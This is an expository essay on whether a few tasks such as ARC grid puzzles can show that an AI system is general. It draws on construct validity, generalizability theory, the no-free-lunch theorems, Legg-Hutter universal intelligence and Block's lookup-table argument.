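# Measuring generality in AI with a few tasks: the problem of construct validity

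## What is claimed when a few tasks are said to show that an AI is general?

In artificial intelligence (AI), generality is the range of different kinds of task that a system can do competently. Nobody can test a system on every task, so any judgement of generality rests on a selection, and researchers disagree about how small and how unusual that selection can be. Some hold that a modest set of well-chosen abstract puzzles is enough, while others hold that only testing across many kinds of work can support the judgement. Psychologists have had a similar dispute for about a hundred years, because people also draw broad conclusions from the few unusual problems in an intelligence test. Most of the concepts that help with the AI dispute come from psychology.

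The best-known case for puzzles is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), a collection of small grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few examples. Chollet argued that the corpus can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. He also argued that it should allow fair comparisons between machines and people, because the puzzles presuppose only knowledge close to what humans have from birth. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject this approach, arguing that "intelligence" has no stable definition and that scores on ARC and similar tests are a poor guide to how well a model answers questions, summarises or writes code. They think evaluators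 should measure breadth itself, on a diverse sample of tasks.

A task is a problem, or a kind of problem, that an evaluator gives to a person, an animal or an AI system and then scores. A battery is a set of tasks whose scores the evaluator interprets together, and a small battery has between one and about a dozen kinds of task. ARC is a very small battery because its many puzzles are all of one kind. The score is the resulting number, usually the share of problems solved. Reliability is how consistent the score would be if the evaluator repeated the measurement with equivalent tasks. Validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the score.

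A test score can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 grid puzzles on Monday and 61 of 100 new ones on Tuesday. The score looks reliable, and an evaluator can quote it as the rate at which the model solves grid puzzles. But testing the model on another 100 puzzles would not help establish whether the score also measures reasoning, intelligence, or generality.

### Three senses of generality

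Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, in effect a list of tasks with a weight for how much each one counts. Let f(t) be the performance of a model M on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the generality of M is

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f(t)],$$

the average score that M would get on tasks drawn at random from Q. The formula contains no term for intelligence. It also contains no privileged set of core tasks, and Dhar and colleagues make much of this: they argue that one can pursue generality without believing in a hidden attribute that produces success ("realism") or in a fixed set of tasks that stands for all the others ("stability").

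This is right as a point about definitions, but it helps less with inference. To estimate the average over Q from scores on three kinds of task, an evaluator must assume either that the three are a fair sample of Q or that success on them is connected with success elsewhere. The second assumption is much like the one that Dhar and colleagues wanted to drop.

The average has a weakness that they point out themselves. Two models can have the same mean although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty h, giving a curve ψ(h), and compute how widely success spreads along the difficulty scale:

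$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh,$$

where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. They take 1/S as a direct measure of generality, on the reasoning that a general system succeeds on nearly everything up to some level and then fails cleanly. The repair has an awkward property, though. Take one system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, and another that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond. S² comes to 1/12 for the weaker system and 8/12 for the stronger, so the weaker one counts as nearly three times as general. The measure makes sense only between systems of about equal capability, and for most purposes the plain average remains the more usable definition, provided that someone has settled what Q is. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks. Representative of what is left to the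 evaluator.

Chollet defines generality as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A system is more general if it gains more skill from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, over a wider range of tasks, and in situations further from those it has already met. Chollet argues that with enough training data or hand-written knowledge, a system can reach almost any level at a chosen task and still be useless at the next one. Skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and the person must have used general ability to learn it, but the same inference doesn't hold for a chess program. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

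That conclusion sets a strict standard, which applies to ARC too. The defence of ARC is that every puzzle has a new rule, so the solver has to learn something each time. But we can't tell from the definition whether a few hundred new rules, all about patterns in grids, amount to a broad range of tasks.

In the remaining sense, a system is general to the extent that it covers the abilities people have. A system that lacks one of these abilities falls short, however well it does on average. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adopted this sense in a 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence.

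A hypothetical system shows that an AI can be general in one of the three senses but not in the others. A company trains it on many labelled examples of a thousand kinds of office work, such as filling in tax forms and summarising contracts. Let Q be the requests that customers send in, 90% of which fall within the thousand kinds. The system succeeds on 95% of those and on 5% of the rest, so its expected performance is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which is high. Its efficiency at acquiring skills is very low, because the engineers need fifty thousand examples to add one new form, whereas a clerk needs three to learn it. Its coverage of human abilities is middling, since it reads, writes and calculates as well as an adult but cannot follow speech or remember yesterday's conversation.

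If the thousand kinds made up only half of Q, expected performance would drop to 0.50, even though the system had not changed. This system would rank near the top on a small battery of office tasks and near the bottom on a small battery of grid puzzles, and each ranking would be correct for the kind of task tested.

### What a score measures

Evaluators do not observe generality directly, in any of these senses, but infer it from an AI's answers. Psychologists call such an inferred attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that construct. The idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), in which the American psychologists Cronbach and Meehl distinguished it from two easier cases.

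An employer can justify testing applicants with blocks by showing that their scores correlate with later job performance. Job performance is then the criterion, the outcome against which the employer checks the test. A teacher who tests twenty words from a spelling list of five hundred can justify the test differently, because the twenty are a sample of a list that everybody agrees the pupils had to learn. Construct validity becomes the issue when people agree on neither a criterion nor such a list. If evaluators agreed on Q and drew their tasks from it, they could justify a measure of expected performance over Q in the same way as the spelling test. But Chollet chose grid puzzles for a theoretical reason and did not draw them at random from the world's tasks, so the conclusion depends on that theory.

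Choosing a criterion to check a test against does not settle whether the test is valid, because the criterion is itself a fallible indicator. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test for "compulsive rigidity" in which the psychologist notes whether a patient counts the dots in a figure. The obvious check is a psychiatrist's opinion of the patient. But in their example the psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. Checking the psychiatrist's opinion would take another criterion, which would need checking in turn, and so on without end. The candidate criteria in AI have the same problem. Users' votes, revenue and the average over a large benchmark each measure something, and each needs an argument that what it measures is generality.

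People can come to trust an indicator more than the criterion that first recommended it. They first took an interest in the mercury column because it roughly agreed with their feeling of hot and cold. The column then proved better than touch. Observers agreed on its readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. Cronbach and Meehl saw a parallel in the Binet scale, an early intelligence test for children, which gained acceptance because its scores tended to match teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists asked what was wrong with the child's study habits or the teachers' judgement. The parallel is incomplete, because psychology had nothing like the kinetic theory to explain why the Binet items worked. An advocate of grid puzzles who expects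 people to trust the puzzle score over a system's record in practical work needs such a theory for the puzzles.

Cronbach and Meehl replaced the single criterion with what they called a nomological network, the system of strict or statistical laws in which a construct occurs. These laws can connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, or constructs with each other. A construct is scientifically acceptable only if at least some of the laws in its network involve something observable.

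They illustrate how a network works with an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. On that evidence, X might measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results show that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they rule out ambition.

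New tasks can also change what an old battery seems to measure. In another of their examples, a psychologist builds an intelligence test from seven subtests. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and recognizing similarities correlate with one another, but reaction time, dividing lines and sensitivity to touch do not correlate with them. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a new test, in which people copy designs with blocks by following instructions given in mime, correlates strongly with the first four subtests. This casts doubt on the verbal interpretation, which the original seven subtests could not have done.

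Evidence of this kind usually sets limits on how far a test measures a trait, rather than showing simply that it does or doesn't. Suppose that a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable differences in the creativity scores don't reflect creativity as defined. If the same test correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory problem that plausibly calls for creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower limit for the share that does. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. Likewise, a claim that ARC "measures" fluid intelligence is a claim that some share of the differences in ARC scores reflects fluid intelligence, and that share can be small.

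All this assumes that people mean the same thing by the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. People who use "general" in different senses would disagree about the office system above in the same way, and no further testing would reconcile them.

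### When a prediction fails

Dhar and colleagues report a case in which a network's prediction failed. They compared models' results on two versions of ARC-AGI with the same models' standing on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. A model with a higher ARC-AGI score did not necessarily do better on LMArena, which they count against tests of the ARC type.

The mismatch between ARC-AGI scores and users' preferences may mean that ARC-AGI doesn't measure fluid intelligence. But Cronbach and Meehl give two other possible explanations for a failed prediction. The theory that led from the construct to the prediction may be wrong. Perhaps users vote for a pleasant tone, which has little to do with fluid intelligence. Or the study may have tested the prediction poorly, for instance because the models had more computing time in one setting than in the other. The mismatch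 shows that ARC-AGI scores are not a safe guide to users' preferences, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

This freedom can be abused, since a test's defenders can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl say that defenders who change the theory to save the test must collect new data for the changed theory, and that they must give up the claim after repeated negative results. Cronbach and Meehl also put the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it for decisions. A developer may keep working on the test in the hope that it will prove valid, but a user has no reason to act on the scores until it does.

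### Too narrow and too broad

A test may leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores may also reflect something outside that construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) called these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, and held that every assessment has both to some degree.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test omits important parts of what it ought to measure. A driving test held entirely in an empty car park is one example. If generality includes coping with vague instructions and long projects, another example is a test of generality that contains only puzzles that have a single right answer, provide complete information and require no memory of earlier puzzles.

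Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when a history exam uses such difficult prose that poor readers fail questions whose answers they know. It can also raise them, as when a musician taking a sight-reading test has already practised the piece. Similarly, an AI model that receives a picture puzzle as long rows of digits may fail only because it loses track of the columns, and a model whose training data included the puzzles may succeed without working anything out.

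In Messick's account, this unwanted variance is reliable. A poor reader does badly on the history examination every time, so repeating the test or adding similar questions makes the score more consistent but does not remove the effect of poor reading.

Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power", which includes communication. Similarly, a model's trouble with rows of digits is a nuisance to someone who wants to know whether the model can infer abstract rules, but someone interested in coverage of human abilities might count losing track of columns as a real gap.

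### From a score to a claim about generality

Almost any sort of evidence can bear on what a score means, so it is hard to know what to collect and when to stop. Michael Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, worried that testers without better guidance would collect whatever was easiest. Kane proposes writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, including its assumptions, as an "interpretive argument". A separate "validity argument" then assesses whether that reasoning holds. The most valuable evidence concerns the assumptions that look most doubtful at the outset.

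For the claim that a few tasks show an AI system to be general, the reasoning runs like this:

observed score → expected score on all tasks of the same kind → an ability → performance on other kinds of task

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 grid puzzles. The score must first accurately reflect what the model did, with no correct grid marked wrong because of a stray character. The first inference is then from these 100 puzzles to all puzzles of the same kind. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on judging tests in simulation-based teaching and elsewhere, lists the evidence relevant to this inference: how the testers sampled the items, how many there were, and how well the items agree with one another. For an AI system, the evaluator must also know that the 100 puzzles were as new to the model as the rest would be.

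Inferring an ability from a success rate requires evidence about what causes the success. Messick thought the most illuminating evidence might come from directly studying how people arrive at their answers. Experiments can also help. If a model solves puzzles by grasping abstract rules, swapping the colours should make no difference, so a steep drop in its success rate would point to some other method. Cronbach and Meehl recall the point that if coaching raises test scores without also improving schoolwork, there is little reason to think the test measures intellectual functioning. When a developer trains a model on puzzles, researchers can likewise check whether it also improves on other tasks.

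Evidence that an ability extends to other kinds of task has to come from those kinds of task. Varied successes count for more than similar ones, because a rival explanation that fits one set of results is less likely to fit them all. The results also have to come from AI systems. Among people, skill at one demanding task is often a fair sign of wider ability, but Chollet's chess argument explains why the same inference isn't justified for machines, and it applies to puzzles as much as to chess.

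An evaluator can rely on a correlation between puzzle scores and performance on everything else without referring to an ability, as the employer does with the blocks. This is legitimate while new cases resemble the earlier ones. Cronbach and Meehl observed that counsellors can seldom do this, because clients bring situations for which nobody has measured the correlation. An evaluator of AI faces the same problem whenever a developer changes how it trains its models. The correlation was measured on the old models, and only an explanation of why puzzle scores went along with the other results could give the evaluator a reason to expect the same of the new ones.

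## How many tasks are needed if they are treated as a sample?

The first, modest step from a score to a claim about generality is to generalize from the tasks in the battery to all tasks of the same kind. An opinion pollster similarly generalizes from a thousand voters to an electorate, and can say how far off the estimate is likely to be. Generalizability theory gives testers a comparable method. Lee Cronbach, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on construct validity, set out the theory with Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

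Generalizability theory treats a score as one draw from the many scores the test-taker could have earned with other tasks, with other markers or on another day. The tester decides which of these alternatives would have been equally acceptable. The test-taker's average over all the acceptable alternatives is the universe score, and the practical problem is how well a score from one small battery estimates it.

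### When the ranking depends on the choice of tasks

V(system) is the variance of the systems' average scores over all the tasks. Some tasks are harder than others for every system, but this does not affect the ranking as long as all the systems attempt the same tasks. Systems also differ in what they are good at, so model A may beat model B at grid puzzles and lose to it at crosswords. Statisticians call this the interaction between system and task. It is the main danger in ranking systems with a small battery, because a different choice of tasks could have reversed the ranking.

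Averaging over n randomly drawn tasks divides the interaction variance by n. The generalizability coefficient is then

$$\frac{V(\text{system})}{V(\text{system}) + V(\text{interaction})/n},$$

the share of the variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between systems. It runs from 0 to 1.

If V(system) = 0.2 and V(interaction) = 0.8, five tasks give 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/5) = 0.56, and twelve give 0.75. Reaching 0.80, a common target in testing, takes 16 tasks, and reaching 0.90 takes 36.

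An evaluator who knows something about the tasks can use fewer of them. Suppose that half of the interaction arises because some systems do better when a task presents its information in pictures and others when it uses words. The evaluator can draw tasks of both types in the proportions in which they occur in the population. Every battery then has the same mix, so this half of the interaction no longer varies between batteries. Only 0.4 remains to average out, so 8 tasks suffice for 0.80 and 18 for 0.90. This reduction depends on identifying the right feature, which requires a theory of the tasks.

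The formula applies when systems are being ranked. A claim that a system solves 90% of some population of tasks is about its level, so the evaluator must also allow for the chance that the sampled tasks happened to be easy. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Robert Brennan describes an imaginary writing test with three essay prompts and two raters. The coefficient is 0.74 for ranking the students and 0.68 for stating how well each one writes, because the second also counts differences in difficulty between prompts and in severity between raters as error. When people call a system general, they usually mean its level, so the lower coefficient is the relevant one.

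V(system) also depends on which systems the evaluator compares. For five similar leading models, it might be 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the same sixteen tasks would then give a coefficient of 0.50, even though they measure each model as precisely as before. So a coefficient estimated from a mixture of strong and weak models doesn't apply to models that are close in ability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to re-estimate reliability as the competing models change.

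### Paper towels, sow bugs and helicopter landing zones

Some of the best-known evidence on how large the interaction is in practice concerns people. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, studied tests in which people carry out a practical task instead of choosing among printed answers. American school reformers favoured such tests because they seemed closer to real skill.

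In their own science study, fifth- and sixth-grade pupils tested which of three paper towels absorbed the most water, used batteries and bulbs to work out the contents of six "mystery boxes", and ran experiments on whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry, light or dark. A mathematics study used written problems such as choosing and justifying the shape of a dog run. In a statewide assessment in California, pupils spent about fifteen minutes at each of five stations. At one, they tested lake water to find out why the fish were dying. In two military data sets, Marine riflemen did jobs ranging from first aid to setting up a helicopter landing zone, and Navy machinist's mates worked in a ship's engine room. At least two raters scored each performance, so the researchers could separate disagreement between raters from the interaction between person and task.

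| Data set | People | Tasks | Variance from person-task interaction | Coefficient with one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science study | 50 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics study | 105 | 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 5 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy | 26 | 11 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps | 150 | 35 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Scores varied little between raters, so one well-trained rater would have been enough. They varied a great deal between tasks, and a pupil who did well on the towels task might do badly on the bugs task. The invented example above, which has a coefficient of 0.20 for a single task, falls in the middle of this range. A dozen tasks would have reached 0.80 only in California.

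Reformers objected that the researchers had defined the subject too broadly, or that the tasks were too different from each other. Shavelson and colleagues replied that California had built its tasks to fit its own science curriculum and still got a large interaction. Making tasks more alike might reduce the interaction, but it might also make them less representative of the subject. Pupils' results varied considerably even from one mystery box to the next.

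The percentages are rough, since some rest on two or three tasks. They also combine stable differences in which tasks each pupil does well with changes in that pattern from one occasion to another. The researchers had 26 of the pupils do two science tasks in May and again in October. The stable interaction between person and task accounted for 32% of the variance, but another 59% came from pupils who did relatively better at one task in May and at the other in October. A test given on a single day cannot separate the two. A later re-analysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, confirmed that both contribute, so sorting tasks by their features may help less than expected. In the worked example, 8 and 18 tasks are enough only if the feature accounts for half of the interaction. If much of the interaction is day-to-day variation, no feature of the tasks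 will account for that part.

AI models are inconsistent too, and may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates the sampling of tasks from the sampling of attempts at each task. People who test AI models have an advantage over teachers, because a model that keeps no memory between attempts can take the same task fifty times without learning from it. Fifty attempts give a good estimate of the success rate on that task, but they can't replace testing on other tasks.

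### A hundred tasks of one kind

A hundred grid puzzles are a hundred tasks but only one kind of task. To see what difference this makes, split the interaction in two. One part arises because systems are better at some kinds of task than at others, and the rest arises within each kind. If the evaluator draws k kinds at random and m tasks from each, the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{V(\text{system})}{V(\text{system}) + V(\text{system} \times \text{kind})/k + V(\text{within kind})/(km)}.$$

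Suppose V(system) is 0.2, as before, and each part of the interaction is 0.4. A hundred tasks of a single kind give a coefficient of 0.33, and a million would also give 0.33, because m does not appear in the term for kinds. A hundred tasks split evenly among ten kinds give 0.82.

Hardy and colleagues applied a fuller version of this formula to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Their main data were 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks, including web navigation, customer service and competitive programming. They projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of concentrating them in one, would raise the coefficient for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Unlimited extra tasks within a benchmark would add at most 0.10. On one web-navigation benchmark, they would raise the coefficient from 0.148 to 0.153. Much of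 the remaining error there came from the harness, the software around the model, and adding tasks does not reduce that error.

These are projections from a statistical model, and the data behind them have many gaps. Most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, and few models had been run on all nine. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers, because it follows from the formula whenever different systems are strong at different kinds of task. Hardy and colleagues also acknowledge that the nine benchmarks represent only the kinds of task people currently build benchmarks for.

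Even within one benchmark, the number of tasks can overstate how many are independent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared how 16 systems did on each task in 52 benchmarks, and counted a task as independent if its results did not correlate above 0.7 with those of tasks already chosen. About 70% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of computer-security problems, met this criterion. In HumanEvalFix, where the system repairs short programs, a few tasks were enough to make most of the others redundant. Correlations based on only 16 systems are imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

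A tester can get a high coefficient from very few tasks by not treating them as a sample. Brennan's *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000) analyzes the California data, where the variance between pupils was 0.298 and the interaction between pupil and task was 0.493. Treating the tasks as a sample gives a coefficient of 0.73 with five tasks and three raters. If the tester declares that these five tasks are the only ones of interest, the interaction counts as part of what the test measures instead of as error, and Brennan's formula for that case gives 0.98 from the same data. The higher figure is appropriate for someone who cares only about those five tasks, but a claim of generality is about tasks outside the battery, so the coefficient that applies to it is 0.73.

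### What a perfect score proves

All these coefficients compare systems with one another. An evaluator who has only one system, and finds that it solves everything, can ask how often it might still fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures on n independently drawn tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

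With no failures on 10 tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%, so a system that passes all 10 could still fail about one task in four. The bound falls to about 10% with no failures on 30 tasks and about 1% with none on 300.

The bound applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew the tasks, and only if the draws were independent. If ten puzzles are written from one template, a system may solve all of them or none, in which case they provide little more evidence than one puzzle.

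The formula can also be applied to kinds of task. If a system solves 300 out of 300 grid puzzles, its failure rate on puzzles of that sort is probably below 1%. But the evaluator has tried only one kind of task, and with n = 1 the upper bound on the share of kinds at which the system fails is 95%. Even this bound is generous, because the formula assumes that grid puzzles were picked at random from all kinds of task, whereas designers choose them deliberately. Picking tasks because they reproduce the ranking of existing models is not random sampling either, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that such selections can do badly once the agents change.

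### Which population?

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows which tasks to sample from. In Brennan's module, an imaginary investigator accepts any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while a colleague might want high-school teachers. The theory doesn't settle which of them is right. The colleague only has to recognize that the investigator's results apply to a different universe of raters. The choice of Q, the weighted list of tasks in Dhar and colleagues' proposed definition of generality, is open in the same way.

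Including every possible task with equal weight does not avoid the choice, because no system would then be better than any other on average. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Suppose the task is to continue a string of 0s and 1s that begins 0, 1, 0, 1. Among all possible strings with that beginning, exactly as many continue with 1 as with 0, so a system that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that always breaks it. The same is true of any other prediction method and any other beginning. Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that the idea of general intelligence would make no sense under this equal weighting.

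Nobody believes the world is like this. Patterns that have held for a while tend to continue, which is why learning from experience works. The theorems allow for general systems, but only relative to a population of tasks in which some have more weight than others.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weights that owe nothing to human interests. They define the intelligence of a system π as

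$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which total reward stays within a fixed limit. V is π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a ten-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand and a twenty-bit program about one in a million. The total therefore depends mostly on performance in simple environments.

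The measure applies to people, animals and machines alike, and it doesn't depend on a disputable list of abilities. It isn't a practical test, since no general procedure can compute K, but it could still give evaluators a target for their tests to approximate. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, which does have a gap. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and it doesn't follow that a test should give most of the marks for simple environments. Many people would want a general system to handle complicated subjects such as tax law.

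Hutter himself raised a more damaging objection with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). The length of a program depends on the reference machine that runs it. Switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment, which is harmless for many purposes. But the weights are powers of two, so a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable system, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. On that machine, a very short program produces an environment that gives reward only while the system being tested behaves exactly as the chosen system would, and gives none after the first deviation.

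Whoever picks the reference machine is again deciding which tasks count. Such machines may be contrived, and a sensible person might choose a natural one, but there is no agreed definition of "natural" for reference machines.

### Arranging tasks by difficulty

Some of the argument about weights is about difficulty, because a system's average depends heavily on how many easy tasks the population contains. Researchers can instead report success separately for each level of difficulty, as a curve ψ(h), which Dhar and colleagues also use. Hernández-Orallo's *I.G.* (2018) calls it an agent characteristic curve, and the area under it is the system's capability Ψ.

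Consider two systems and a scale of difficulty from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. The second solves half of the tasks at every level. Both solve 50% overall and both have a capability of 5, but few people would call them equally general. The first is dependable within its limits, whereas the second fails half of the trivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo captures the difference with a quantity called spread,

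$$z = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \;-\; \Psi^2},$$

and defines generality as 1/z. For the first system the integral is 12.5, so z = √(25 − 25) = 0 and generality is infinite. For the second the integral is 25, so z = √(50 − 25) = 5 and generality is 0.2.

Dhar and colleagues adopted this idea but defined the spread as a variance around the average difficulty, which makes a weak system look more general than a strong one even when both have a clean cut-off. Under the original formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a spread of zero, and so does a system whose cut-off is at difficulty 2.

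The curve also shows that a few tasks are enough when a system has a clean cut-off. Solving one task then means that the system can solve all easier ones, so the evaluator only needs to find the cut-off. On a scale with 63 levels, this takes six tasks if the evaluator starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time. But this works only for a system already known to be fully general in Hernández-Orallo's sense. To check that, the evaluator has to sample the easy tasks, even though they seem hardly worth setting. A system that fails half of the easy tasks would pass five of them in a row only once in 32 tries, so five are usually enough to expose it. If a system fails one easy task in twenty, the evaluator needs 59 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

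Hernández-Orallo allows the difficulty scale to be derived from properties of the tasks, such as the resources needed to find a solution, or from the results of some population of test-takers. This choice can determine how general a system appears. If the evaluator takes the system that solves half of everything and relabels the tasks it solves as easy and the rest as hard, its curve becomes a perfect step and its generality infinite. Nobody would do this openly, but a scale based on human results can similarly lower a machine's measured generality, because it labels as easy whatever people find easy, and the machine might have a clean cut-off on some other scale that nobody has thought of.

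Even with a scale that everyone accepts, a flat line at 50% can mean different things. The system may fail at random, or it may solve every task presented in words and none presented in pictures. Anyone who wants to predict whether it will solve the next task needs to know which is true, but the curve is the same in both cases.

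## Why does a small battery need a theory of its tasks?

A theory of a task explains what it takes to succeed at it: what the solver has to notice, remember, know or infer, and which features of the task make each of these harder. An evaluator with a good random sample of tasks could estimate a system's generality without such a theory, but one kind of puzzle, or five, is not such a sample. Anyone who still wants to draw a conclusion about generality has to argue roughly as follows:

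1. A few kinds of task are too few to represent all kinds by sampling.
2. Success on them is therefore evidence about other kinds only if something connects them, such as an ability that they all require.
3. Success is evidence of that ability only if the system is unlikely to have succeeded without it.
4. The ability is evidence of success on other tasks only if the system also meets their other requirements.

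Scores alone contain no information about what tasks require, so that has to come from a theory of the tasks.

### From puzzles to an ability, and from the ability to other tasks

A battery would need to sample only one kind of task if systems that were good at that kind were always good at the rest. But researchers would have to test systems on many kinds of task to find out whether this was true.

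An evaluator can also connect tasks through a correlation measured on earlier models, which is enough as long as developers keep training models in much the same way. An evaluator who relies on a shared ability instead has to specify which tasks it helps with, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out an ability that helps with every conceivable task.

How strongly success supports the ability depends on how easily a system could succeed without it. Let A be the ability. By Bayes' rule,

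$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that a system has the ability, and a system with the ability passes 90% of the time. If a system without it passes 1% of the time, a pass raises the odds to 90 to 1. If a shortcut lets 30% of the systems without the ability pass, a pass raises the odds to only 3 to 1. Doubling the number of puzzles leaves the odds at 3 to 1 if the shortcut works on every puzzle. The evaluator needs to show that this system probably didn't use another method, not that no other method could exist.

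An evaluator who wants to predict a model's performance on other tasks from a small battery needs some account of those other tasks, as well as a theory of the battery's own tasks. This is easy to overlook. Suppose that grid puzzles and tax returns both require inferring a rule from examples. A tax return also requires knowing the law, reading a bad scan and noticing that a page is missing, so success at the puzzles shows at most that rule inference won't be the obstacle. A psychologist who tests adults can usually take the reading and the noticing for granted, because most adults can do both, but an evaluator of AI can't.

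### A machine that has stored every conversation

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes the extreme case of succeeding by another method. It criticizes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In Block's example, programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store them in a machine. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the reply recorded there. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

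This machine would pass, although it only looks things up. Block concluded that good answers are not enough for intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often call the example a knockdown objection to the test.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, bases a reply on the fact that nobody could build the lookup-table machine. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions that would almost certainly expose it if it were false. A conversation can work this way because a judge could type far more things than any machine could store replies to. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a judge who types 500 characters, or about 90 words, has around 2⁵⁰⁰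 plausible things to type, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table with one reply on every atom would cover about one in 10⁷⁰ of the possible conversations, so it would almost certainly not cover the judge's. A machine that answers sensibly must therefore be working out its replies in some more compact way.

Larger storage hardly helps the table pass a longer test. *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, a supplement to a later paper (Shieber, 2014), uses the radius of a memorizing machine's storage and the density of information in it to derive the longest test the machine could survive. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by eight, which is 2³, so it lengthens the test by only three bits, or about three typed characters. The reply gives a statistical proof, which is weaker than a logical one. Shieber (2006) considers this weakening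 too slight to matter in practice, and that seems right, since evaluators don't need to guard against a machine larger than the universe.

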